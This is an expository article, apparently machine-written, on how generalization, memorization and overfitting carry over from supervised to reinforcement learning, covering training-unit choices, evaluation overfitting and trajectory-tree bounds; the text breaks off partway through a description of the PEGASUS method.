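# Generalization, memorization and overfitting in reinforcement learning: which supervised-learning concepts carry over

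## What the three concepts mean in supervised learning, and what reinforcement learning changes

Generalization, memorization and overfitting are terms from supervised learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to predict an output from an input by studying examples that come with the right answer. The standard example is sorting photographs by what they show. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by acting, for example by steering a simulated robot or playing a video game. It receives a numerical reward for what happens and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Reinforcement learning researchers borrowed all three terms, but the supervised definitions assume a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, and an agent that produces its own data has no obvious equivalent of either.

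### Risk, gap and overfitting

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain the supervised theory with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs that each show one of ten kinds of thing, such as a frog or a truck. A classifier is a function $h$ that takes a photograph $x$ and returns a label. The theory assumes an unknown probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over pairs of photograph and correct label $y$, and it treats every pair, in the training data or afterwards, as an independent draw from $\mathcal{D}$. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each mistake, normally 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The true risk of $h$ is its expected loss on a fresh draw. The empirical risk is its average loss on the $n$ training pairs:

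$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\ell(h(x),y)], \qquad L_S(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h(x_i),y_i).$$

The generalization gap is the difference $L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) - L_S(h)$. A classifier that mislabels 2% of its training photographs and 12% of new ones has a gap of ten percentage points. Researchers can't compute the true risk $L_{\mathcal{D}}(h)$ because they don't know $\mathcal{D}$. They estimate it with the average loss on a test set, which is part of the data held back from training.

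The gap shows how far to trust the training score, but not whether the classifier is good. As Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a model that guesses at random on both sets has a gap of zero, and a gap of zero proves little if the test set is easier than the training set. Judging quality requires a comparison with the Bayes optimal classifier, which has the lowest true risk that any classifier could have. That risk need not be zero. If one label in ten is wrong for reasons invisible in the photograph, even the best classifier disagrees with a tenth of the labels.

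*Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* (Barto and Dietterich, 2004) describes overfitting as what happens when a classifier makes no errors on its training examples but does badly on new ones. The paper gives two causes, noise in the examples and a sample too small to represent the distribution. In both cases, the learner fits accidental features of the sample. The classical remedy is to limit the functions it can choose from. If the class of functions has limited capacity (roughly, limited ability to fit arbitrary data), then with enough examples the empirical risk of every function in the class is close to its true risk. But if the class is too small, even its best member predicts poorly, which is underfitting.

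### Random labels

Large neural networks have far too much capacity for this guarantee to apply. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this most clearly in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 training set with the usual settings, but replaced every label with one picked at random. One photograph of a frog might be labeled "truck" and another "ship", so the labels had no relation to the images. The networks still fitted them, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. The table gives accuracies in percent, without data augmentation or weight decay (two common precautions against overfitting).

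| Network | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet (small version) | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

With ten classes, random guessing gives 10% accuracy. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, a network reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million images randomly labeled with 1,000 categories.

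Fitting random labels is pure memorization. No pattern connects the labels to the pictures, so a network can get them right only by fitting each picture individually. More generally, memorization is behaviour that is fitted to particular training instances and does not follow from anything they share with new ones. It also comes in degrees. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the fraction. Each network had learned the remaining pattern and also memorized the exceptions.

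A perfect fit to the training data is not necessarily a symptom of overfitting. In the left half of the table, Inception fits its true labels perfectly and still gets 86% of new photographs right. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this benign interpolation. They describe experiments in which test error first falls as models grow, rises towards the size at which a perfect fit becomes possible, and falls again beyond that size. Why this happens is still disputed, but it undermines the popular definition of overfitting as a large generalization gap, which Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) use in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose that a tenth of the labels are unpredictable noise. A classifier with a perfect fit has an empirical risk of zero and a true risk of at least 0.1, so its gap is at least ten percentage points however much data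 it had, even if no classifier could do much better on new examples. It is safer to reserve the word overfitting for fitting accidental patterns in the training data in a way that worsens performance on new examples.

### Agents, mazes and seeds

A five-by-five maze with walls between some cells can introduce the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and can move up, down, left or right, but a move into a wall leaves it where it was. Reaching the exit in the top right corner gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one run from start to finish. All other moves give a reward of 0.

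The standard model of such a problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states (here, the agent's possible positions), a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state for each state and action, a reward function, and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. If the agent sees only part of the state, its policy may use the whole history of its observations.

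The return is the total reward of an episode, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that takes the shortest route of eight moves gets a return of $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$, while one that takes twelve moves gets $0.9^{11} \approx 0.31$. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows $\pi$. For the shortest-route policy, it is 1 in the cell next to the exit, 0.9 one cell further back, then 0.81, and so on. Many algorithms learn an estimate of this function and derive the policy from it.

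If the maze floor is slippery, so that one move in ten fails at random and the agent stays put, the same policy earns different returns in different episodes, and its value is the average return. Agents mostly train in a simulator, a program that acts as the environment. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the next state as a fixed function of the current state, the action and random noise $\epsilon_t$, so that $s_{t+1} = W(s_t, a_t, \epsilon_t)$. The noise comes from a random number generator, and the seed is the number that starts the generator. If the slippery maze is run twice with the same seed and the same actions, the same moves fail.

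This kind of noise is unusual in supervised learning, where the noise in a photograph, for example, comes from the world and nobody has a complete list of it. Zhang and colleagues (2018) observe that the seed is the only source of noise in a simulator, and that with a fixed seed and enough data an agent will encounter all of it. They consider memorization inevitable under those conditions.

A single maze is one MDP, and a program that generates a different maze for each number it is given defines a family of MDPs. The mazes may differ in their walls, starting cell, exit and floor colour. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) gave such families their name. A contextual MDP is a set of contexts and a rule that assigns an MDP to each of them, all with the same states and actions. The paper's example is a website whose visitors behave differently according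 to age, gender or device, none of which can be observed directly. In the version that Kirk and colleagues use, the environment draws a context from a distribution at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the episode ends.

Game benchmarks follow this pattern closely. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games whose levels are generated by a program. Researchers usually train an agent on a finite set of levels, 500 in the hard setting or 200 in the easy one, and test it on the full distribution.

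The word "seed" has two meanings here, which causes some confusion. A level seed picks the maze, while another seed may pick which moves slip once the agent is inside. In Procgen, transitions are deterministic, so the level seed determines everything. In general, one could treat every seed as a context, which would make the slippery maze a family of deterministic mazes. Kirk and colleagues don't do this because nobody controls this randomness in the real world.

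### What changes when the learner acts

The most basic difference is that nobody tells the agent the right action. Barto and Dietterich compare it to a person walking around with a mobile phone in search of a signal. Each reading shows how good the current spot is, but not where to go. One can still define a loss, the regret, which is the reward at the best spot minus the reward at the chosen one. But the learner would have to know the best spot to compute it, and by then it would no longer need the loss. In the maze, an agent that reaches the exit in twelve moves receives 0.31 and cannot tell from that reward that 0.48 was possible. So there is no empirical risk in the supervised sense, and there are no labels to randomize. Tests of memorization in reinforcement learning have to randomize something else, such as the reward.

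Reinforcement learning also has no fixed input distribution $\mathcal{D}$, because each policy produces its own distribution over states. A supervised learner has no influence on which photographs it sees, but an agent that always turns right at the first fork never sees the left half of the maze. If it later learns to turn left, its data change.

In reinforcement learning, a mistake can also change the situations that the learner faces next. Suppose that a program learns to steer a car by copying an expert driver. Its training data contain only positions that a good driver gets into. Barto and Dietterich describe what happens when one error takes the right wheels off the road. The expert was never in that position, so the program has no example to go by and may well drive off the road altogether. Even if it is correct 99.99% of the time on the expert's positions, a single wrong position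 can lead to an arbitrarily bad outcome. Supervised theory can simply average over errors because misreading one photograph does not affect the next.

Reinforcement learning is easier than supervised learning in one respect, because a simulator can supply fresh data on demand. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained nine agents on CoinRun, a platform game that builds each level from a seed. Eight agents had fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels. The ninth got a new level in every episode, about two million in all, and did best on unseen levels. An agent trained this way has no finite set of levels to memorize, and its training score already measures its performance on new levels. Barto and Dietterich had argued much earlier that too large a space of functions leads to high error rates in supervised learning but to slow learning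 in reinforcement learning, because the agent must explore much more to gather the data that remove the overfitting.

In supervised learning, training performance usually drops a little as examples are added, because there is more to fit. But in many Procgen games, Cobbe and colleagues found that once the training set passed a certain number of levels, agents did better on it as it grew. They attribute this to an implicit curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help with others. If they are right, the training score already reflects some generalization, so subtracting the test score from it does not isolate what the agent failed to generalize.

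Researchers long trained and tested agents in the same environment, as in the popular benchmarks that Kirk and colleagues single out, Atari games and the simulated robots of MuJoCo. When the two environments are identical, the gap between training and test performance is zero by construction. That may also explain why the field made little use of regularization, the standard set of precautions against overfitting in supervised learning. As Cobbe and colleagues suggest in their CoinRun paper, regularization offers no visible benefit when the training and test sets are the same. Testing in the training environment is reasonable for a task like chess, where the agent only needs to play well under the rules it trained on. It becomes a problem when the environment is a stand-in for something more varied.

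### Two senses of generalization

Generalization in reinforcement learning can therefore mean two things. In the older sense, an agent generalizes to states it has not visited within one MDP. It needs to do this when there are too many states to try, as with camera images, which hardly ever repeat exactly. In the newer sense, an agent generalizes to new environments. For example, it trains on levels 1 to 200 and then has to find the exit in level 201 without further training. Kirk and colleagues restrict their survey to this second sense and call it zero-shot generalization. Usage varies. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues used "within-task generalization" for tests on new seeds of the same simulator and "out-of-task generalization" for tests where the simulator's settings change. A new wall layout from the same maze generator fits both descriptions.

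Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) show in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* that one can often remove the formal distinction between the two senses. If the agent sees a picture of the whole maze, including the walls, the exit and its own position, the picture contains everything that affects what happens next. One can therefore treat the pictures as the states of a single large MDP. The level number then determines only the first picture, so a new level is a new starting state. Hallak and colleagues had considered the same construction and disliked it because the large MDP splits into parts with no transitions between them.

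Those missing passages suggest a better distinction, based on whether the agent could have met a state during training. Weltevrede and colleagues call a state reachable if some policy has a nonzero chance of meeting it during training. A test level might have the same walls, exit and floor as level 7 but start the agent in a different cell. If a path leads to that cell from the old starting cell, the agent could have met this situation in training, and more exploration of level 7 would have prepared it. If the test level has a wall layout that occurs nowhere in training, the agent cannot meet any of its states beforehand, however long it explores, and has to rely on what the new maze has in common with the old ones.

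Exploration may still help indirectly in that case. In an example by Weltevrede and colleagues, the agent must reach the centre of a cross from one of its four arms, and each of the four training levels has its own starting arm and background colour. Along the best routes, colour perfectly predicts the right move, so a policy can learn to rely on colour alone, which leaves it no basis for choosing a move when the background is white. If the agent also visits the other arms in every level, colour no longer predicts the right move. Their experiment in Four Rooms, a grid of four rooms joined by doorways, weakly supports this. They added random moves to the training data of an agent that learns values with a neural network. Its training return hardly changed, but its return in unseen layouts rose slightly, even though its value estimates for the training layouts became less accurate.

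## What counts as a training example: a state, an episode, a seed or an environment

In the supervised formula for empirical risk, $n$ is clearly the number of labeled photographs, but in reinforcement learning it could be the number of states, episodes, seeds or environments. An agent in the slippery maze may pass through a million states in a hundred thousand episodes while encountering only three seeds and one maze. Each choice of unit gives "training set" and "test set" a different meaning.

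### States

The state seems closest to a supervised training example, such as a photograph, because it is what the policy takes as input. The training set is then the states the agent visited, and the test set is states it did not visit. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, considered recording the agent's experience and holding part of it out of training, as in supervised learning. They rejected this because it tests only how well an agent uses data it already has. An agent that barely explores could pass with a policy that works only in a tiny part of its environment.

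They sort states instead by how the trained agent could get to them. On-policy states are those it meets when it follows its own policy. Off-policy states are those that only some other policy would reach. No policy can get to the unreachable states from the start. For on-policy states, Witty and colleagues require two things of an agent that estimates values. Its estimate $\hat{v}(s)$ must be close to the return $v_\pi(s)$ that it really gets, and that return must be close to the best achievable one, $v^*(s)$:

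$$|\hat{v}(s) - v_\pi(s)| < \delta, \qquad v^*(s) - v_\pi(s) < \beta.$$

An agent that meets both conditions has high "repetition" performance. It has high "interpolation" performance if it meets them for every action in the off-policy states, and high "extrapolation" performance if it does so in the unreachable states. Researchers who test an agent where it trained are measuring repetition, the weakest of the three.

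One can produce off-policy states by forcing a few random moves on the agent or by dropping it into the middle of a game that a person or another agent has started. Producing unreachable states requires changing the simulator. Witty and colleagues rebuilt the Atari game Amidar, in which the player earns points by covering the line segments of a grid while avoiding five enemies. When they filled in one segment before the start, a trained agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude, even though the change if anything brings the player closer to finishing the level.

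An agent can pass a test of interpolation without carrying anything over from one state to another. If it stores a separate number for every state in a table and explores until it has visited every reachable state, every entry will be right. Witty and colleagues use this case to argue that only extrapolation matches what most people mean by generalizing. In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) similarly suggest that "generalize" may not be the best word, because a policy that completely overfits to the reachable states would "generalize" to them perfectly.

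States also make a poor unit because they are not independent draws. A thousand consecutive positions in one maze share the same walls, so they provide only one observation of what walls look like. It is also misleading to call success in a new maze from the same generator "extrapolation". The agent could not have reached that maze during training, but Weltevrede and colleagues note that the test is still in-distribution, because its starting states come from the same distribution as those used in training. It makes more sense to count each item the generator drew, such as a maze, as one training example.

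### Episodes and seeds

In *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) treat an episode as the counterpart of a labeled photograph in image classification, and the reward as the counterpart of the loss. They note that the match is imperfect because changing the policy changes the episodes, whereas changing the classifier leaves the photographs the same.

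This makes it hard to set episodes aside for testing. If a researcher withholds a tenth of the recorded episodes, those episodes show what earlier versions of the policy did, and the current version would have acted differently. The researcher can run new episodes with the current policy, but then has to decide how they should differ from the training episodes. In a simulator, that means deciding which random numbers to change, so the seed becomes the unit instead of the episode.

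Unlike an episode, a seed stays the same when the policy changes. *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) makes this precise by defining an instance as a function that takes any sequence of actions and returns the states, observations and rewards that follow. If the agent repeats the same actions, it gets the same results. An instance is like a tree that branches at every move. With four possible moves and episodes of ten moves, a single instance contains $4^{10}$ paths, about a million. The policy determines which path the agent takes but does not change the tree, so Bertran and colleagues regard the instance as the equivalent of a supervised sample.

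They also prove that the transition probabilities in a random set of instances match the true probabilities on average, though those in a small set can be far off. In the slippery maze, each move fails with probability 1/10. With three seeds, the agent can only see the first move fail at a rate of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, never 1/10.

Zhang and colleagues built their 2018 definition of generalization error on seeds, since they saw no other way to separate training from testing in a simulator:

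$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} R\big(s_t,\pi(s_t)\mid s_0=s_{\mathrm{tr},i}\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T} R\big(s_t,\pi(s_t)\mid s_0=s_{\mathrm{te},i}\big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of training seeds and $M$ is the number of test seeds, which was 100 in all their experiments. The $i$-th training seed produces the starting state $s_{\mathrm{tr},i}$, and the $i$-th test seed produces $s_{\mathrm{te},i}$. The first term is the average return on the training seeds, and the second is the average on the test seeds. The subtraction is in the reverse order from supervised learning because more reward is better, while more loss is worse.

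In this formula, a seed determines only the starting state. That is enough for a task like Thrower, in which a simulated arm throws a ball at a box and the seed sets the box's position. In the slippery maze, the seed would also have to determine when the agent slips. In another task from the same paper, each seed corresponds to one masked image of a handwritten digit. The agent gradually uncovers the image by moving a small window over it and earns a reward for naming the digit. A generalization gap remained even with 10,000 training seeds.

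Zhang and colleagues used the Thrower task to measure both within-task generalization, to new seeds, and out-of-task generalization, to changed settings. An agent trained on one seed scored about −101 on the test seeds, and an agent trained on 100 seeds scored about −50. Multiplying the starting state by 100, which put it far outside the training range, lowered both agents' scores by about 9 points. In this task, having too few training seeds lowered scores far more than a drastic change of settings did.

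The "out-of-task" label covers two situations, though. The test simulator may come from the same family as the training simulators, as when a generator produces one more maze, or from outside it, like the inflated starting states in Thrower. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also conflates the two. It sensibly advises engineers who train controllers for computer networks to hold out whole scenarios, such as link failures and days of high load, as well as seeds. But it states the rule as requiring different distributions for training, validation and testing. Anyone who follows that literally can't tell whether a bad test score comes from too few training scenarios or from test scenarios of a different kind.

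### One policy with several gaps

The remaining candidate is the environment itself, meaning one level or one context of a contextual MDP. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, give the standard form. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of an environment, $\Theta$ the distribution they come from, and $R_\theta(\pi)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $\theta$. For $n$ training environments, the gap is the expectation, over the draw of those environments, of

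$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{\theta_i}(\pi) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Theta}\,[R_\theta(\pi)].$$

The formula has the same form as the one for seeds, but $R_\theta(\pi)$ is already an average over everything random inside the environment. In the maze, this means the slips are averaged out before we count training examples.

An invented example shows how much depends on what counts as a training example. An agent earns 10 points, without discounting, if it reaches the exit of the slippery maze within a limited number of moves. It trains in one maze on three seeds, so it meets the same three patterns of slips repeatedly. Its policy takes in its position and the number of moves made so far. It has learned what to do in the combinations of position and move count that come up on those seeds, so it always gets out and earns 10. On a fresh seed, a slip at an unfamiliar moment can put it in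 a combination it has never trained on, and it gets out only six times in ten, for an average of 6. In new mazes, it gets out one time in ten, for an average of 1.

| What is new in the test | Training score | Test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same maze, same three seeds) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The slips | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| The maze, with random slips in both scores | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| The maze and the slips | 10 | 1 | 9 |

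The policy is the same in every row. It has a gap of 4 with the seed as the unit, and a further gap of 5 with the maze as the unit. The training score also changes with the unit. For the maze, it is 6, the average over all possible slips in the training maze. A researcher who instead subtracts 1 from the 10 in the training log gets a gap of 9 and attributes all of it to the new walls, although part of it is due to the slips.

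The example also shows why a gap should be read alongside a random agent's return. If an agent that moves at random also averages 1 in new mazes, the policy has carried nothing over from the training mazes. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) reports such a case in the Procgen game Heist, where the return on held-out levels is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

Irpan and Song conclude from cases like the maze that the line between randomness within an MDP and randomness between MDPs "may be subjective". In their terms, the policy in the example memorizes on two layers, since it has memorized both three seeds of one maze and the maze itself. They consider both valid generalization problems. Kirk and colleagues do not treat the seeds of a stochastic MDP as contexts. They assume that the simulator picks its seed at random every time, which leaves only the gap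 of 5.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The mathematics allows either description, as Irpan and Song hold, but whether training reused the same few slips or drew new ones in every episode is a fact about the experiment. If the simulator drew new slips each time, there was no finite set of seeds to memorize, and the convention of Kirk and colleagues leaves out nothing important. If training reused a few seeds, as in the example and in some of the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the convention hides a real failure. Kirk and colleagues mention such failures themselves, in policies that fail on unseen seeds for the starting state.

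So a gap means little until the researcher reports which random draws they reused in training and which they redrew for the test. Which gap matters depends on what the policy is for. A robot that will only work in one warehouse with a slippery floor needs to cope with new slips, but the gap of 5 doesn't matter for it. That gap does matter for a robot vacuum cleaner that has to work in thousands of homes.

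### Are new levels a different distribution?

Wang and colleagues split the generalization gap into an intrinsic error, caused by training on a finite sample, and an external error, caused by a shift in the distribution. They class the gap in CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels, as mostly external because the numbers of levels used for training and testing differ, even though the difficulty parameters come from the same distribution. Cobbe and colleagues, who built the game, draw training and test levels from one distribution and instead treat the gap as a measure of overfitting.

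Wang and colleagues reach their interpretation by treating the episode as the unit. The CoinRun agent with an unlimited supply met about two million levels, one per episode, so an agent with the same training budget and only 500 levels plays each about 4,000 times. Wang and colleagues quote a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value. For a policy chosen in advance and returns between 0 and 10, the average over two million independent episodes is within about 0.01 of its expected value with 95% probability. For 500 independent levels, the margin is about 0.6. (A trained policy depends on its data, which makes the true margins wider.) Counting episodes therefore leaves almost no sampling error, so the whole gap has to be a shift from "these 500 levels" to "all levels", whereas counting levels gives a small sample, where we should expect sizeable sampling error.

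It is better to count levels as the training examples. An agent that replays 500 levels is doing much the same thing as a supervised learner that goes through its photographs many times, and nobody counts each pass over the photographs as a new set of examples. A difference between the number of training and test levels is also not enough to make a distribution shift. If it were, every supervised test with training and test sets of different sizes would involve one.

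The two readings also make different predictions. Sampling error shrinks with more draws, whereas a shift remains however many levels are drawn from the wrong distribution. The gap in CoinRun shrinks as training levels are added, as sampling error would. Later authors have mostly treated levels as the samples too. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) applied Wang and colleagues' bound for intrinsic error with the number of sampled levels as the sample size. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the gap to the limited number of training environments, even when they come from the test distribution. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) connects distribution shift with training on "out-of-context" levels, whose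 parameters lie outside the set that the agent is supposed to master.

In some benchmarks, it is unclear what counts as a training example. Song and colleagues use one with 47 training levels and 11 test levels from the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. Game designers made these levels, and no generator exists to produce more. The distribution of possible Sonic levels is hypothetical and nobody can sample from it, so nobody can check whether the 11 test levels are typical of whatever produced the 47 training levels.

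### Training and testing in one environment

Testing an agent in the same environment it trained in, with the same randomness, leaves no generalization gap to measure. This is harmless if that environment is the whole task, as with chess or the control of one particular machine.

Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), accept this but think it rarely applies to research. Nobody needs a policy for Mountain Car, a classic benchmark in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Researchers publish scores on it as evidence that a learning method would work elsewhere. When scores are used this way, the method itself can overfit, because the researcher chooses its learning rate, state representation and initial value estimates, usually after many trials on the same benchmark.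 Whiteson and colleagues call this environment overfitting. In the extreme case, a "learning algorithm" contains the best policy for Mountain Car from the start, never changes it, and outscores every method that actually learns.

Here the unit is the environment, and the sample size is often one. Whiteson and colleagues think that reinforcement learning is especially vulnerable to overfitting. In supervised learning, limited data keep the designer unsure about the distribution, which gives some protection against tailoring a method to it. A public simulator removes that protection by giving the designer unlimited data. *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2009) had argued earlier that overfitting also does more harm in reinforcement learning. Retuning a supervised method for a new problem takes only computing time, but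 a reinforcement learner that is supposed to earn reward while it learns loses reward with every bad setting it tries.

Engineers want specialized methods, so Whiteson and colleagues distinguish fitting from overfitting. Fitting means tailoring a method to the target distribution, the range of environments it is meant for, at the expense of environments outside that range. Overfitting means tailoring it to the test at the expense of the target distribution. A method for flying helicopters can therefore be useless at backgammon without being overfitted.

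They go further and say that if the target is a single environment, there is nothing to learn about and one could use planning instead. This seems too strong, because learning can still be worthwhile when one environment is the entire target. For example, the rules of chess are fully known, but programs still learn to play it because nobody can search the whole game.

Whiteson and colleagues' remedy is to evaluate methods on a generalized environment, a set of environments $\Theta$ with a probability distribution $\mu$ over it. One example is a helicopter that has to hover in a wind of unknown speed, different in every trial. In the open version, designers know the distribution and can practise on as many draws as they like, but the evaluator tests their agents on new draws, so designers can't tune to the particular winds in the test. If the distribution is only a rough guess at real conditions,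 designers might exploit its inaccuracies. For this case, the researchers propose a secret version, in which designers see only a fixed set of environments and a third party keeps the distribution hidden. They consider this practical for competitions, but probably not for comparing methods over many years, because the distribution would have to stay secret the whole time.

Whiteson and colleagues tried the open version on tile coding, which divides the range of each state variable into tiles and stores values for the tiles. Ordinary tile coding needs to know these ranges in advance. The experiment compared an adaptive variant that learns the ranges as it goes, a baseline with fixed ranges wide enough for every environment, and a "cheater" that got the exact ranges each time. The environments were randomly distorted copies of Mountain Car and two other classic tasks. For each approach, they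 tried 3,024 settings on 25 environments and ran the best one on 100 new ones. The adaptive variant clearly beat the baseline in all three tasks and roughly matched the cheater. In a single environment, a designer could look up the ranges, so adapting would bring no advantage. Whiteson and colleagues admit that they built the distribution to favour adaptation. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of evaluation can detect a useful property that a single benchmark would miss, but it gives little evidence of how often real tasks need that property.

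Scores from several environments are harder to combine than classification errors because the scale of a reward is arbitrary. Mountain Car, for example, could subtract 1,000 points per step instead of 1. The environment with the largest numbers therefore dominates an average score, and also a generalization gap averaged over dissimilar environments. Whiteson and colleagues suggest counting how often one agent outscores another in the same environment. When they pooled their three tasks, the adaptive agent with the best average did significantly worse by this count than the agent they had selected through pairwise comparisons.

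Tuning is still a concern. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that it can substantially improve published baselines and change their ranking. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends that researchers name their training and evaluation environments, keep the two sets separate if possible, and compare algorithms only on the evaluation set. Separate sets stop an agent from scoring well by memorizing its training environments, but researchers can still adjust a method until its evaluation score goes up, so the final test needs environments that nobody has tuned on. Procgen can generate unlimited new levels, but only for the same 16 games. The sample size for judging whether a method would work in a new game is therefore 16, and researchers have been tuning on all of those games for years.

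## When the policy chooses its own data: how sampling theory is recovered

Because a policy influences which episodes the agent sees, Wang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as the reverse of supervised learning. A new policy changes the distribution of episodes and leaves the reward function alone, whereas a new classifier changes the loss and leaves the distribution alone. Write $\mathcal{D}_\pi$ for the distribution of episodes $\tau$ that policy $\pi$ produces, and $R(\tau)$ for the return of an episode. The two learning problems are then

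$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\ell(h(x),y)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{D}_\pi}\,[R(\tau)].$$

The learner's choice appears inside the brackets on the left but in the distribution on the right. The usual argument for trusting a training score applies only to the left-hand form, so theorists have looked for ways to rewrite the right-hand problem in that form.

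### From one policy to a million

Suppose that someone writes down a policy before seeing any data and runs it for $n$ independent episodes. If returns lie in a range of width $c$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the average return differs from the expected return $J(\pi)$ by at most

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For a range of width 1, 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), this margin is about 0.043.

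However, a learner chooses its policy after seeing the episodes, and picks one that did well on them, so the bound no longer applies. Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 episodes with each of a million policies for a game of pure luck, in which every policy wins half the time and gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The averages will scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.016, and the highest will be about 0.58. The margin of 0.043 is correct for well over 95% of the policies, but if the researcher picks the policy with the highest average, that average will be too high by about 0.08.

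The standard repair is to ask for a margin that holds for all policies at once. If the class $\Pi$ contains $|\Pi|$ policies, each gets an equal share $\delta/|\Pi|$ of the permitted failure probability. The chance that the margin fails for even one of them is then at most $\delta$. This is called a union bound, and it gives

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With a million policies, the margin is 0.094, which is wide enough to cover the policy that scored best by luck. It grows to only 0.110 with a billion, because it depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm.

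A thousand labeled photographs can test a million classifiers, because every classifier can be checked against every label. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1999), in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, observed that experience in reinforcement learning can't be reused this way. An episode in which the agent turned right at the first fork provides almost no information about a policy that turns left there. If every policy needs its own 1,000 episodes, a million policies need a billion, so the amount of data grows with $|\Pi|$ rather than with its logarithm.

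### Fixing the random numbers in advance

Kearns and colleagues made experience reusable by using a simulator that can start from any state. In the two-action case they describe, the simulator runs both actions from the starting state and records the next state, observation and reward for each. It then does the same from each resulting state, and so on for $H$ steps. The result is a "trajectory tree" with a branch for every possible sequence of actions, much like the instances that Bertran and colleagues later defined. Any deterministic policy follows one path through the tree, so a single tree yields a return for every such policy, just as a labeled photograph yields a loss for every classifier.

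With a finite class of policies, the union bound now works as it does in supervised learning, and the number of trees grows with $\ln|\Pi|$. For infinite classes, Kearns and colleagues used the VC dimension, a classical measure of capacity. Here it is the size $d$ of the largest set of observation histories on which the policies can produce every possible combination of the two actions. For example, if each policy chooses its action by checking whether a weighted sum of its current observations exceeds a threshold, $d$ is the number of parameters.

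The proof counts the distinct rows of returns that the policies can produce on a set of $n$ trees. If two policies get different returns on some tree, they must choose different actions at some node of that tree. The $n$ trees have about $n \cdot 2^H$ nodes in total, and a class with VC dimension $d$ can label that many nodes in at most $(e\,n\,2^H/d)^d$ ways. There are therefore at most that many distinct rows of returns, even if the class contains infinitely many policies. The margin depends on the logarithm of this number, which grows only linearly with $d$ and $H$ and logarithmically with $n$. It doesn't depend on the number of states, so the result holds for arbitrarily complicated environments.

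Building the trees takes a lot of computation. With two actions and 20 steps, each tree has about two million nodes. Kearns and colleagues suggest building only the branches that the search for a policy visits, but the worst case is still exponential in the length of the episode.

Ng and Jordan (2000), in *PEGASUS*, replaced the tree with a list of numbers. A simulator computes the next state from the state, the action and random noise, and they supply the noise from outside as a number $p$ between 0 and 1. In the slippery maze, the simulator leaves the agent in place if $p \le 0.1$ and carries out the move otherwise. Their method has four steps:

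1. Draw a starting state and a list of random numbers $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_H$, one for each move. Ng and Jordan call this a scenario.
2. Draw $n$ such scenarios and keep them.
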